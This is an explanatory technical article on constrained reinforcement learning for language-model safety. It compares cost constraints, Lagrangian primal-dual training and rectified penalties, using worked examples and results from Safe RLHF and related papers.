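# Large penalties as safety guarantees in constrained reinforcement learning

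## Safety constraints, cost models and penalties

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured cost within a limit. In robotics, for example, a drone should reach its waypoint quickly without hitting anything on the way. More recently, researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models, where the cost is a score for how harmful a piece of text is.

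A common technique in both settings is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the cost is too high, then run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the modified reward. The intuition is that breaking the limit is never worthwhile if the penalty is large. Whether this holds depends on exactly what is limited and what is penalized, and researchers have defined both in several ways.

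### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model receives a prompt, x, and produces a response, y. It assigns a probability to each response it could produce, and this probability distribution, written π(y | x), is the model's policy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of shifting the policy towards responses that people like. It starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, called the reference policy, π_ref. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model r, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Most work assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the preference (the Bradley–Terry model):

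P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means that people prefer the first response about 88% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E is over prompts from a training distribution and responses sampled from the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, and is zero when the two agree. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that the objective includes the KL term partly because the reward model may be wrong, and a policy that optimises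 too hard against an inaccurate score ends up exploiting the inaccuracy.

This objective does not include harm. Annotators could mark harmful answers down when they compare responses, but helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer, where a fuller answer follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer. Annotators asked for one overall preference must each decide how to weigh the two. In the paper's data, annotators agreed about 62% of the time on a single overall preference, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately.

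### The constrained problem

Separating the two judgements gives two scores, and a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the natural way to model them. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each step, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose cumulative cost stays within the limits. The constraint is feasible if at least one available policy satisfies it.

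Text generation fits this mould, as Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set out in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (word fragments) written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends it. When the scores arrive only for a complete response, one can also treat the whole response as a single action, and the sums over time disappear. That gives the Safe RLHF problem:

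maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

Here c is the cost model, a learned function that scores how harmful a response is, and d is the cost limit. In practice developers keep the KL term in the objective as well. (Dai and colleagues write the constraint as E[c] + d ≤ 0, so their d has the opposite sign: a positive value in their notation demands a mean cost below zero.)

They first wrote down the stricter problem they wanted to solve, with c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the policy might give, but then constrained the average cost instead because reinforcement learning does not handle the strict version easily. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) make the same change in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, and for the same reason: the strict version requires the cost of every possible response to stay under the limit, and nobody can enumerate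 the responses.

Expected cost is also convenient because it has the same form as expected reward. For any weight λ, the mean of r − λc is the mean of r minus λ times the mean of c. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for the popularity of the expected-cost version. Any algorithm that can maximise a reward can maximise r − λc. Algorithmic convenience therefore strongly influenced a choice on which a good deal of safety depends.

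### How the cost model learns its scores

The cost model in Safe RLHF learns from two kinds of human judgement. Annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe, where a safe response poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then pick the more harmful of two responses to the same prompt.

Comparisons alone would not be enough. If c fits them well, so does c + 100, because only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula. A model trained that way can rank responses, but it has no zero point, and a limit on the cost would mean nothing. The safe/unsafe labels pin the zero down. Write y₁ for the more harmful response of a pair (Dai and colleagues call it the "winner", since it wins on cost), and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. Training minimises

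−E[log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂))] − E[log σ(s₁·c(x, y₁)) + log σ(s₂·c(x, y₂))].

The first term pushes the score of the more harmful response above the score of the other. The second pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. A harmful response with a score of +2 adds only 0.13 to the second term, while the same response with a score of −2 adds 2.13. After training, a positive score marks a response as unsafe and a negative score marks it as safe.

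Dai and colleagues justify the second term with an imaginary response y₀ that sits on the boundary between safe and unsafe and scores zero. Labeling a response harmful then means judging it more harmful than y₀, so the Bradley–Terry model fits both labels and comparisons.

These scores have no lower bound. If σ(c) is read as the fitted probability that a response is more harmful than the boundary case, a score of −3 corresponds to about 5% and a score of −9 to about 0.01%. Both responses are safe by any ordinary standard, but the second counts three times as much as the first toward lowering an average score.

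Other designs, such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), avoid this. Pandit and colleagues drop the comparisons, train a classifier only on safe/unsafe labels, and pass its output through the sigmoid σ, so every score lies between 0 and 1. They drop the comparisons mainly because they think comparisons can cause harmless responses to be scored as unsafe, but bounding the scores also changes what one can prove.

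### Three strengths of constraint

"The cost must stay within the limit" can mean at least three things.

An expected-cost constraint, E[c] ≤ d, limits the average. Single responses may exceed d by any amount.

A chance constraint limits how often violations occur: P(c > d) ≤ δ, for some tolerated probability δ such as 1%.

An almost-sure constraint requires P(c > d) = 0.

The almost-sure constraint implies the other two. If no response exceeds d, then the mean cannot exceed d, and the violation rate is zero, which satisfies any δ. The expected-cost constraint implies neither of the others. Suppose the limit is zero, 90% of responses score +1 and 10% score −9. The mean is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint even though 90% of its responses are unsafe.

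Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation", where very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Their example has two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. Because the average is taken over prompts as well as responses, safe answers about gardening can offset dangerous answers about something else.

Real models come close to this. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained versions of Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of zero and scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. The version they judged best had a mean cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 49% of those responses scored above zero. This version still met the constraint, and it was the correct choice under the terms of the problem because it earned more reward than the other constrained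 models in the comparison. In one of their experiments, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer because the model already satisfied that constraint.

Developers need not set the limit at zero. Dai and colleagues introduced d to control the probability of harmful responses. Beaver-v1, the model from their first round of training, had a mean cost of −11.64 ± 10.14 in Liu and colleagues' test, and the same bell-curve assumption puts about 13% of its responses above zero. A lower mean tends to bring fewer violations, but how many fewer depends on the shape of the distribution, which the constraint does not control. The margin also came with a lower mean reward, 0.39 for Beaver-v1 against 4.26 for the version Liu and colleagues preferred.

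Even without negative scores, a limit on expected damage can allow individual runs to exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until the agent moves right. If total damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times. When the limit applies only to expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. This policy also averages 5 units of damage, but one run in six does none and about one in three does more than 5.

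Chance constraints also have a gap. If δ is 1% and the probability covers prompts and responses together, a policy can satisfy the constraint by answering 99% of prompts safely and failing every time on the other 1%. Someone who knows which prompts those are can reliably get a harmful answer.

Peng and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)" to find a language model that satisfies the equivalent of the almost-sure constraint on every prompt. One reason is that a language model picks tokens through a softmax function, which gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response has a positive probability too. Giving a response zero probability requires an extra mechanism that rules it out. Wachi and colleagues also note that almost-sure formulations usually achieve greater safety but lower reward.

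### From an average to a probability

There is one case in which a limit on the average does limit the frequency of violations, and it needs only that costs are never negative. Pick a cut-off a > 0. Any response that scores at least a contributes at least a to the total, and every other response contributes at least zero. So the mean is at least a times the share of responses that score a or more. Rearranged, this is Markov's inequality:

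P(c ≥ a) ≤ E[c]/a.

With a mean cost of 0.05 and a cut-off of 0.5, the cost model can flag at most 10% of responses, whatever the shape of the cost distribution. Without assumptions about that shape, no tighter bound is possible, because a policy that scores exactly 0.5 on a tenth of its responses and 0 on the rest reaches 10%.

Pandit and colleagues' scores meet the condition, but Safe RLHF's do not. If the scores have a known lower bound, one can add a constant to make them all non-negative and then apply the inequality, but this seldom helps. For scores that never fall below −9 and have a mean of zero, the inequality allows up to 90% of responses to score +1 or more, which is the case worked out above.

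Even where the inequality applies, it can guarantee a flagged share of at most one in a thousand at the same cut-off only if the mean cost is no more than 0.0005. Harmless responses also add to that mean. Pandit and colleagues' examples include two responses that people labelled safe and that their cost model scored 0.05 and 0.35, both below the 0.5 cut-off. If all of a policy's responses scored 0.35, none would be flagged, but the mean would be seven times a limit of 0.05.

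A cleaner option is to set the cost to 1 when a response crosses the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a flag, so for single responses the expected-cost constraint is the same as the chance constraint.

When behaviour unfolds over many steps, the expected number of unsafe steps differs from the probability of any failure. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train humanoid and flying robots and focus on the probability of staying in a safe set of states for the whole episode. If one episode in a hundred goes wrong and spends ten steps in the unsafe region, the expected count is 0.1, while the probability of any failure is 0.01. The expected count can never be smaller than the probability, so a limit on the count is a safe substitute for a limit on the probability, as Wachi and colleagues prove.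 However, it can also rule out policies whose probability of failure was acceptable.

### Three penalties

The penalties that researchers subtract from the reward come in three main forms.

The linear penalty, λ·(c − d), rises with a response's cost score c and becomes a bonus when c is below the limit d. Safe RLHF uses this form, raising the multiplier λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it while the average is under.

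The rectified penalty, λ·max(0, c − d), applies only to the part of the cost c above the limit d and gives no bonus for costs below it. Peng and colleagues rectify each response's cost and then average the results. Pandit and colleagues instead average the costs first and then rectify the average, and they state that their version enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample.

The unsafe-output penalty is a fixed amount M for every flagged response, however far past the cut-off it lies, and zero for the others. Ji and colleagues use a similar penalty, a large constant that applies once a response has used up its safety budget.

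When the limit and the cut-off are both zero, the policy with 90% of its scores at +1 and 10% at −9 shows how much the choice matters.

| Penalty | Charge at +1 | Charge at −9 | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | λ | −9λ | 0 |
| Rectified after averaging | – | – | 0 |
| Rectified for each response | λ | 0 | 0.9λ |
| Fixed amount per flagged response | M | 0 | 0.9M |

Under the first two, this policy incurs no penalty, even with λ raised to a million, because λ is multiplied by zero. Under the other two, it incurs a penalty on nine out of ten responses, so the size of the penalty begins to matter.

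The cost model's score is the only information about harm in all of these formulas, so any guarantee derived from them is a guarantee about the score. "At most 1% of responses are unsafe" means that c exceeds its cut-off on at most 1% of responses, but c is a trained network and can misclassify them. The unified cost model that Dai and colleagues built from all three rounds of their data agreed with human safety labels on about 86% of test responses.

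## How Lagrange multipliers set the penalty, and what they guarantee

A developer who subtracts the linear penalty λ·(c − d) has to choose λ. If λ is too small, the policy breaks the cost limit, and if it is too large, the policy gives up reward for more safety than the limit requires. The right value depends on how much reward the available policies must give up to lower cost, which nobody knows before training. The primal-dual method, which Safe RLHF uses, avoids having to know it in advance by adjusting λ during training.

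### The training loop

The method starts by putting the reward and the constraint into one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ·(E[c] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training then repeats three steps.

1. Hold λ fixed and update the policy to increase L. The term λd is the same for every policy, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward.
2. Sample responses from the updated policy and average their costs, which gives an estimate ĉ of the expected cost.
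3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η·(ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size.

If the limit is 0, the measured mean cost is 2 and η is 0.1, then λ goes up by 0.2. If the mean cost is −2, λ goes down by 0.2, though never below zero. In optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable, which is why the method is called primal-dual.

Implementations differ in how far they take the first step. Dai and colleagues alternate between small updates to the language model and small updates to λ. Liu and colleagues, whose constrained Llama-2 models appeared in the previous section, analyse a version that finds the best policy for the current λ before moving on. With the KL term in the objective, that policy has an exact formula:

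π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. One extra unit of cost multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e^(−λ/β).

### Weak and strong duality

An example shows why one might expect this loop to find the right λ. An agent chooses between an unsafe action with reward 1 and a safe action with reward 0, and it may take the unsafe action at most 10% of the time. Let θ be the probability of the unsafe action. The best permitted policy has θ = 0.1 and an average reward of 0.1.

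The Lagrangian is θ − λ(θ − 0.1), or θ(1 − λ) + 0.1λ, and D(λ) is its largest value over all policies. With no penalty, D(0) = 1, because the agent always takes the unsafe action. With penalties, D(0.5) = 0.55 and D(2) = 0.2. All three values exceed 0.1, the best reward that the constraint permits.

This is weak duality, and it holds for any constrained problem. A policy that meets the constraint has E[c] − d at or below zero, so the penalty term leaves its score unchanged or raises it. For every λ, the highest penalised score is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any permitted policy. The lowest such bound is the most informative, and the third step of the loop moves λ towards the value that gives it. Liu and colleagues show that the slope of D at λ is d − E[c] under the best policy for that λ, so raising λ while the cost is over the limit lowers the bound.

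Strong duality means that the lowest ceiling equals the best permitted reward. It holds in the example, where both are 0.1, but it can fail when the agent may not randomise. Suppose the agent must choose θ = 0 or θ = 1. Only θ = 0 is permitted, so the best permitted reward is 0. The lowest ceiling is still D(1) = 0.1, because the Lagrangian always has a maximum at one of these two values. The difference between the ceiling and the reward is the duality gap, which disappears if the agent may randomise.

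### Why CMDPs have no duality gap

Strong duality is less obvious for decisions over many steps. It usually depends on concavity, and expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does later. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by describing a policy through its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action.

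Expected reward is linear in the occupation measure because it is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the agent collects it. Expected cost is linear for the same reason. The possible occupation measures form a convex set, so for any two policies there is a third whose occupation measure lies halfway between theirs. So if one policy earns 10 at a cost of 4 and another earns 2 at a cost of 0, some policy earns 6 at a cost of 2.

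Because policies can be mixed, the curve of best permitted reward against the cost limit lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, so it is concave. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the optimal multiplier, λ*, which measures how much extra reward is possible per unit of cost when the limit is loosened slightly.

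The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy meet the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Eitan Altman's monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* contains the result for finite sets of states and actions, and Paternain and colleagues prove it for continuous ones. They also consider neural networks that can only approximate a policy. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the resulting occupation measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so a long horizon requires a more accurate network.

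The argument is shorter for a language model that gives one response per prompt. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the response probabilities, and subtracting the KL term makes the objective concave. Liu and colleagues derive strong duality directly from these properties.

Slater's condition also limits how large λ* can be. Suppose a cautious policy earns R₀ and keeps its expected cost below the limit by a margin ξ. Its penalised score at λ* is R₀ + λ*ξ. By strong duality no policy's penalised score at λ* exceeds the best permitted reward, R*, so

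λ* ≤ (R* − R₀)/ξ.

In the two-action example, the cautious policy is θ = 0, which earns a reward of 0 and satisfies the constraint with a margin of ξ = 0.1. The bound is (0.1 − 0)/0.1 = 1, which equals λ*. When every safe policy is barely safe, ξ is tiny and the multiplier may have to be very large.

### A correct multiplier can still give an unsafe policy

So there is a correct λ, and the loop moves λ towards it. In the two-action example, however, training with the correct λ does not necessarily produce the correct policy.

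The part of the penalised value that depends on the policy is θ(1 − λ). If λ is below 1, the best choice is θ = 1, and the agent takes the unsafe action every time. If λ is above 1, the best choice is θ = 0, and the agent never takes it. At λ = 1, this part is zero for every θ, so the policy the developer wants, θ = 0.1, is tied with the policy that is unsafe 100% of the time. No value of λ makes θ = 0.1 the only optimal policy.

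*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives nearly the same example. An agent can stay in a safe state or step into failure, where it receives a reward of 1 and, one step later, a penalty p. Let θ be the probability that it steps into failure. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1. The penalised value is 0.1·θ·(1 − 0.1p), so θ = 0.1 is optimal only when p = 10, and every other θ is then optimal too.

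This is consistent with strong duality, which guarantees that the best permitted policy is among the maximisers of the Lagrangian at λ*. Other maximisers may still violate the constraint. Massiani and colleagues point out that some convergence proofs for primal-dual algorithms assume that the policy the algorithm finds is feasible, even though its feasibility is in doubt.

They trace the problem to randomness in the optimal policy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP with a nonzero risk allowance generally needs a random one, which uses its allowance by sometimes taking a risky action. Subtracting a linear penalty, weighted by λ, turns the constrained problem back into an ordinary one, where a random policy can be optimal only if the actions it mixes have equal value. The correct λ makes those values equal, so the penalized objective doesn't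 determine how often the policy should choose each action.

The multiplier also doesn't indicate the limit, since λ* would still be 1 if the developer raised the allowance from 10% to 40%. If the allowance is zero, however, any λ above 1 gives the right answer, θ = 0. A later section covers a general theorem that Massiani and colleagues prove for this zero-risk case. A nonzero allowance also works if the penalty applies only to the excess over 10%, as the next section explains.

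The KL term gives language models some protection here. It makes the objective strictly concave, so each λ has exactly one best policy. Suppose the reference policy takes the unsafe action half the time. The formula for π_λ then gives θ = σ((1 − λ)/β), where σ is the sigmoid function, so a suitable λ does produce θ = 0.1. How precisely one must set λ depends on β.

| β | λ that gives θ = 10% | θ if λ is 0.05 too low |
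|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 94% |

A small error in λ has little effect when regularisation is strong. As regularisation becomes weak, the policy behaves almost as it does in the unregularised example, and an error of 0.05 increases how often it is unsafe from 10% to 94% of the time.

### Guarantees about the average of many policies

When no λ gives the right policy, the loop can cycle between safe and unsafe policies. In the two-action example without the KL term, suppose that λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the loop's first step always finds the best policy, picking the safe action when there is a tie. For the first 12 rounds, λ is below 1 and the agent always takes the unsafe action. Each of these rounds exceeds the limit by 0.9 and raises λ by 0.09, until it reaches 1.08. The agent then always takes the safe action, and λ falls by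 0.01 a round. After nine safe rounds λ is 0.99, so the agent is unsafe for one round, which raises λ back to 1.08, and the pattern repeats.

In the long run the policy is unsafe in one round in ten, so the average over rounds is exactly the 10% that the developer allowed. But no round uses the policy θ = 0.1, so a developer who stops training at an arbitrary point gets either an agent that is always unsafe or one that earns nothing.

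The average comes out right because λ keeps a running total of violations. Each round adds η times that round's excess cost to λ, and cutting λ off at zero can only make it larger than the plain sum. Starting from λ = 0, this gives after K rounds

average excess cost ≤ λ_K/(ηK).

As long as λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as K grows. In the example, the average unsafe rate is 20% after 100 rounds, 11% after 1,000 and 10.1% after 10,000. Most convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods have this form. They bound the average over all rounds, so they don't guarantee that the policy from the last round meets the safety limit.

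*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem arises in ordinary tasks. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step solves this exactly, but no fixed weights on the two regions force that solution. If one region's weight is larger, the robot never needs to visit the other. If the weights are equal and below 1 (the reward for a step at the base), the robot is at the base half the time, which leaves too little for the regions. If they are equal and above 1, it stays in one region permanently. If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies score equally.

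In 2019, the same four authors concluded from the zero duality gap that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. They corrected this in 2021, writing that such methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy, and that one cannot stop at some iteration and claim that its policy is close to optimal.

They instead prove a result for a system that never stops adjusting λ. Along a single endless run, the time averages meet every requirement with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far any single step can be from the required average. The probability-one guarantee applies to the long-run averages, not to each step. They therefore recommend training a policy that takes λ as an extra input and continuing to update λ after deployment.

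This works well for the robot, whose task is about shares of time, but much less well for a chatbot. If the limit allows one answer in ten to be harmful on average, a chatbot could meet it by giving safe answers for nine weeks and harmful ones throughout the tenth.

### What recent proofs for human feedback assume

Two recent lines of work extend these guarantees to training from human preferences. Du and colleagues build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without a separate reward model. If a policy is optimal for some reward under KL regularisation, its probabilities determine the differences in that reward, so DPO can fit the policy directly to human comparisons.

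Adding a constraint gets in the way, because annotators compare responses by helpfulness or by harm, and nobody compares them by r − λc. Liu and colleagues had dealt with this by scoring every response with trained reward and cost models and generating new comparisons from r − λc. Du and colleagues rearrange the formula for π_λ instead, so that it expresses the cost:

c = (r − β·log(π_λ/π_ref))/λ + a term that depends only on the prompt.

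They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons to obtain r, then choose the policy whose implied costs best fit the harm comparisons. This requires two trained models, one fewer than Safe RLHF.

To update λ, their algorithm samples responses from the current policy and asks several people whether each one is safe. It converts the share who answer "unsafe" into a cost using the inverse sigmoid function, so 73% becomes a cost of about 1. After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of the K policies, chosen uniformly at random.

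With high probability, the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are each at most a term proportional to 1/√K plus an estimation error. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which Du and colleagues consider reasonable because a model that refuses harmful questions would satisfy it. It also assumes that the developer knows an upper bound on (R* − R₀)/ξ, that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that true rewards and costs stay within known limits. The estimation error is small only if the comparison data cover the responses that the trained policies give. A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons during training, so the initial data no longer need to cover those responses.

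In the two-action example, drawing one policy from the cycle and deploying it gives a 90% chance of an agent that is always safe and a 10% chance of one that is always unsafe. The expected cost over the draw is exactly at the limit, but the deployed agent's cost may be far above it. A developer could instead draw a new policy for every response, but would then have to keep all K models. With a strong KL term, the policies differ less from round to round, so it matters less whether the developer draws once or for every response.

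The estimation error is also enormous at realistic scale. When costs range from −C to C, one factor in the error grows roughly like e^C, which is about 22,000 for C = 10. Another factor is the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 responses of ten tokens. The theorem establishes that the method has no built-in bias and would reach the right answer with unlimited data, but it gives no useful bound on the excess cost of any model someone could train in practice.

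Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat interactions that continue over many steps, and they use human feedback without fitting a reward model or a cost model. They assume Slater's condition, finitely many states and actions, and a policy with a separate parameter for every state–action pair. For their first algorithm, both the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation are at most of order

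1/√T + L·√(log M / M) + γ^H/(1 − γ),

where T is the number of rounds, M is the number of people who judge each query, H is the length of the behaviour they see, and L measures how sensitive the conversion from votes to values is. Cutting the first term in half takes four times as many rounds. The algorithm needs comparisons for every state–action pair in every round, so they offer a second one with fewer queries, whose first term shrinks only as T^(−1/4). Halving that takes sixteen times as many rounds.

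Both bounds compare the average safety value over rounds with the requirement, so a round that is safer than necessary can offset one that falls short, much as very safe responses can offset unsafe ones within a single policy. The accompanying experiment is a simulation with 10 states, 4 actions and simulated annotators. The first algorithm quickly came close to the optimum and gained little from more than 64 annotators per query. The second was slower, and its performance dropped more when there were few annotators. Liu, Kline and Wei leave neural-network policies and real language models to future work.

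### The Safe RLHF experiments

Safe RLHF came with no convergence guarantee of this kind, and the evidence for it is experimental. In 2023 Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but gave harmful answers about as often as harmless ones. They trained it in three rounds. In each round they generated three to six responses per prompt, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models on the judgements, and ran the primal-dual loop. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model with prompts and added the successful ones to the training set.

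Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the model after the third round. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. A 238-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

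This is a large improvement, but it can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the prompts, the comparisons and the cost model also changed between rounds. The first cost model classified 96% of its test responses correctly as safe or unsafe, while the second, trained in the round that introduced the adversarial prompts, classified 85% correctly. The 2.45% is also a measured result that no theorem guarantees. In the third round the model already met its constraint, and training mostly improved helpfulness.

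Dai and colleagues isolated the multiplier's effect by training models with seven fixed weights on the cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and having GPT-4 compare each with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive multiplier still did better on the two measures together.

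Another fixed weight might have matched the adaptive run. In theory, when the objective includes the KL term, training to the optimum with λ fixed at λ* gives exactly the best permitted policy. The adaptive run may have done better because λ* lay between two of the seven fixed weights, or because a changing weight helps when training stops short of the optimum. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, but it does show that the adaptive method spares developers a search that they could easily get wrong.

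Du and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. Because collecting fresh human feedback in every round is expensive, they tested two other versions instead of the algorithm in their theorem. One fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusted λ using a cost model released by Dai and colleagues. On a test set of safety prompts, the models with λ fixed at 2 or more scored better than most earlier methods. Less than an hour of adaptive training then improved the λ = 2 model considerably. Beaver-v3, which has no theoretical guarantee, still did better on those prompts than any of Du and colleagues' models.

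## Penalties that apply only above the cost limit

In the two-action example, no weight on the linear penalty forces the agent to take the unsafe action exactly 10% of the time. The rectified penalty fixes this. With θ again as the probability of the unsafe action, the agent now pays only for the excess over the limit, so it maximises

θ − λ·max(0, θ − 0.1).

Up to θ = 0.1 there is no penalty, and the value rises with θ. Above 0.1, each extra unit of θ adds 1 to the reward and λ to the penalty, so the value falls if λ is greater than 1. The maximum is then at exactly θ = 0.1, whether λ is 1.01 or 1,000. If λ is below 1, the agent takes the unsafe action every time. If λ = 1, every θ from 0.1 to 1 gives the same maximum value.

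So the developer no longer has to find λ* exactly and can use any larger λ. The penalty also includes the limit, so if the developer raises the limit to 40%, the best policy moves to θ = 0.4 with no change to λ.

With weak KL regularisation, setting λ slightly too low made the agent unsafe nearly all the time. The rectified penalty doesn't prevent this, because the two penalties are identical above the limit. It does help when λ is too high, because every value above the correct one still gives an unsafe rate of exactly 10%.

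These results depend on the developer averaging the cost before rectifying it. Suppose the developer instead rectifies the cost of each action and then averages. The unsafe action has a cost of 1, which is 0.9 over the limit, so the agent maximises θ − 0.9λθ. This is linear in θ, so the best policy is again always safe or always unsafe, unless all policies tie. Only averaging first lets the agent use a 10% allowance, but it also lets safe outputs offset unsafe ones.

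### How far over the limit the best policy can go

A simple bound holds well beyond this example. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R and that at least one policy, π₀, meets the constraint. Let π̂ be a policy that maximises

E[r] − λ·max(0, E[c] − d),

and let e be the amount by which its expected cost exceeds d. The feasible policy π₀ pays no penalty, so its penalised score is at least 0. The score of π̂ is at least as high, but it can't be more than R − λe. So R − λe ≥ 0, which gives

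e ≤ R/λ.

With R = 1 and λ = 20, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most 0.05. Doubling λ halves this bound. The argument doesn't use concavity, duality or randomisation, so it also applies to the best setting of a neural network's parameters, as long as some setting is feasible.

KL regularisation adds one term. The score of π₀ can now be as low as −β·K₀, where K₀ is its KL divergence from the reference policy, while the score of π̂ is still at most R − λe because the divergence is never negative. The bound becomes

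e ≤ (R + β·K₀)/λ.

π₀ can be any feasible policy, but the best choice is the one closest to the reference policy. One candidate is the reference policy restricted to responses that cost at most d. If a fraction p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt meet this limit, the divergence on that prompt is log(1/p), which is 0.69 when half of them do and 6.9 when one in a thousand does. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the numerator rises from 1 to 1.07 in the first case and to 1.69 in the second. The KL term therefore makes little difference unless acceptable responses are extremely rare under the reference policy.

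### When a finite penalty removes the violation

The bound is loose in the two-action example. At λ = 2 it allows an excess of 0.5, but the actual excess is zero. The bound doesn't account for the agent having a policy, θ = 0, that stays strictly below the limit.

Suppose that some cautious policy has an expected cost of at most d − ξ, so that its margin is ξ. Let V(t) be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most t. Since an agent can mix policies, V is concave, as the previous section showed. It follows that V(d) lies on or above the straight line that joins V(d − ξ) to V(d + e). The cautious policy earns at least 0, so

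V(d) ≥ V(d + e)·ξ/(ξ + e).

Now suppose that the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by e > 0. Moving back to the limit would lose at most a fraction e/(ξ + e) of the reward, which is at most R·e/(ξ + e), and would save λe in penalties. Since the policy is already the best available, the saving can't be larger than the loss. So λe ≤ R·e/(ξ + e), and therefore

e ≤ R/λ − ξ.

If λ is above R/ξ, the right-hand side is negative, so no excess is possible. The best policy meets the limit and earns V(d), the most any permitted policy can earn. With R = 1 and ξ = 0.05, any λ above 20 is enough. At λ = 16, the excess is at most 0.0125, compared with 0.0625 from the simple bound. With the KL term, R + β·K₀ replaces R throughout, where K₀ is now the divergence of the cautious policy.

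The true threshold is λ*, and R/ξ is a worst-case value for it. In the two-action example, R/ξ is 10, although any penalty coefficient above 1 works. Developers don't know λ* before training, but they can estimate ξ by checking how low the cost model scores a policy that refuses everything. If refusals score 0.35 and the limit is 0.4, the margin ξ is only 0.05.

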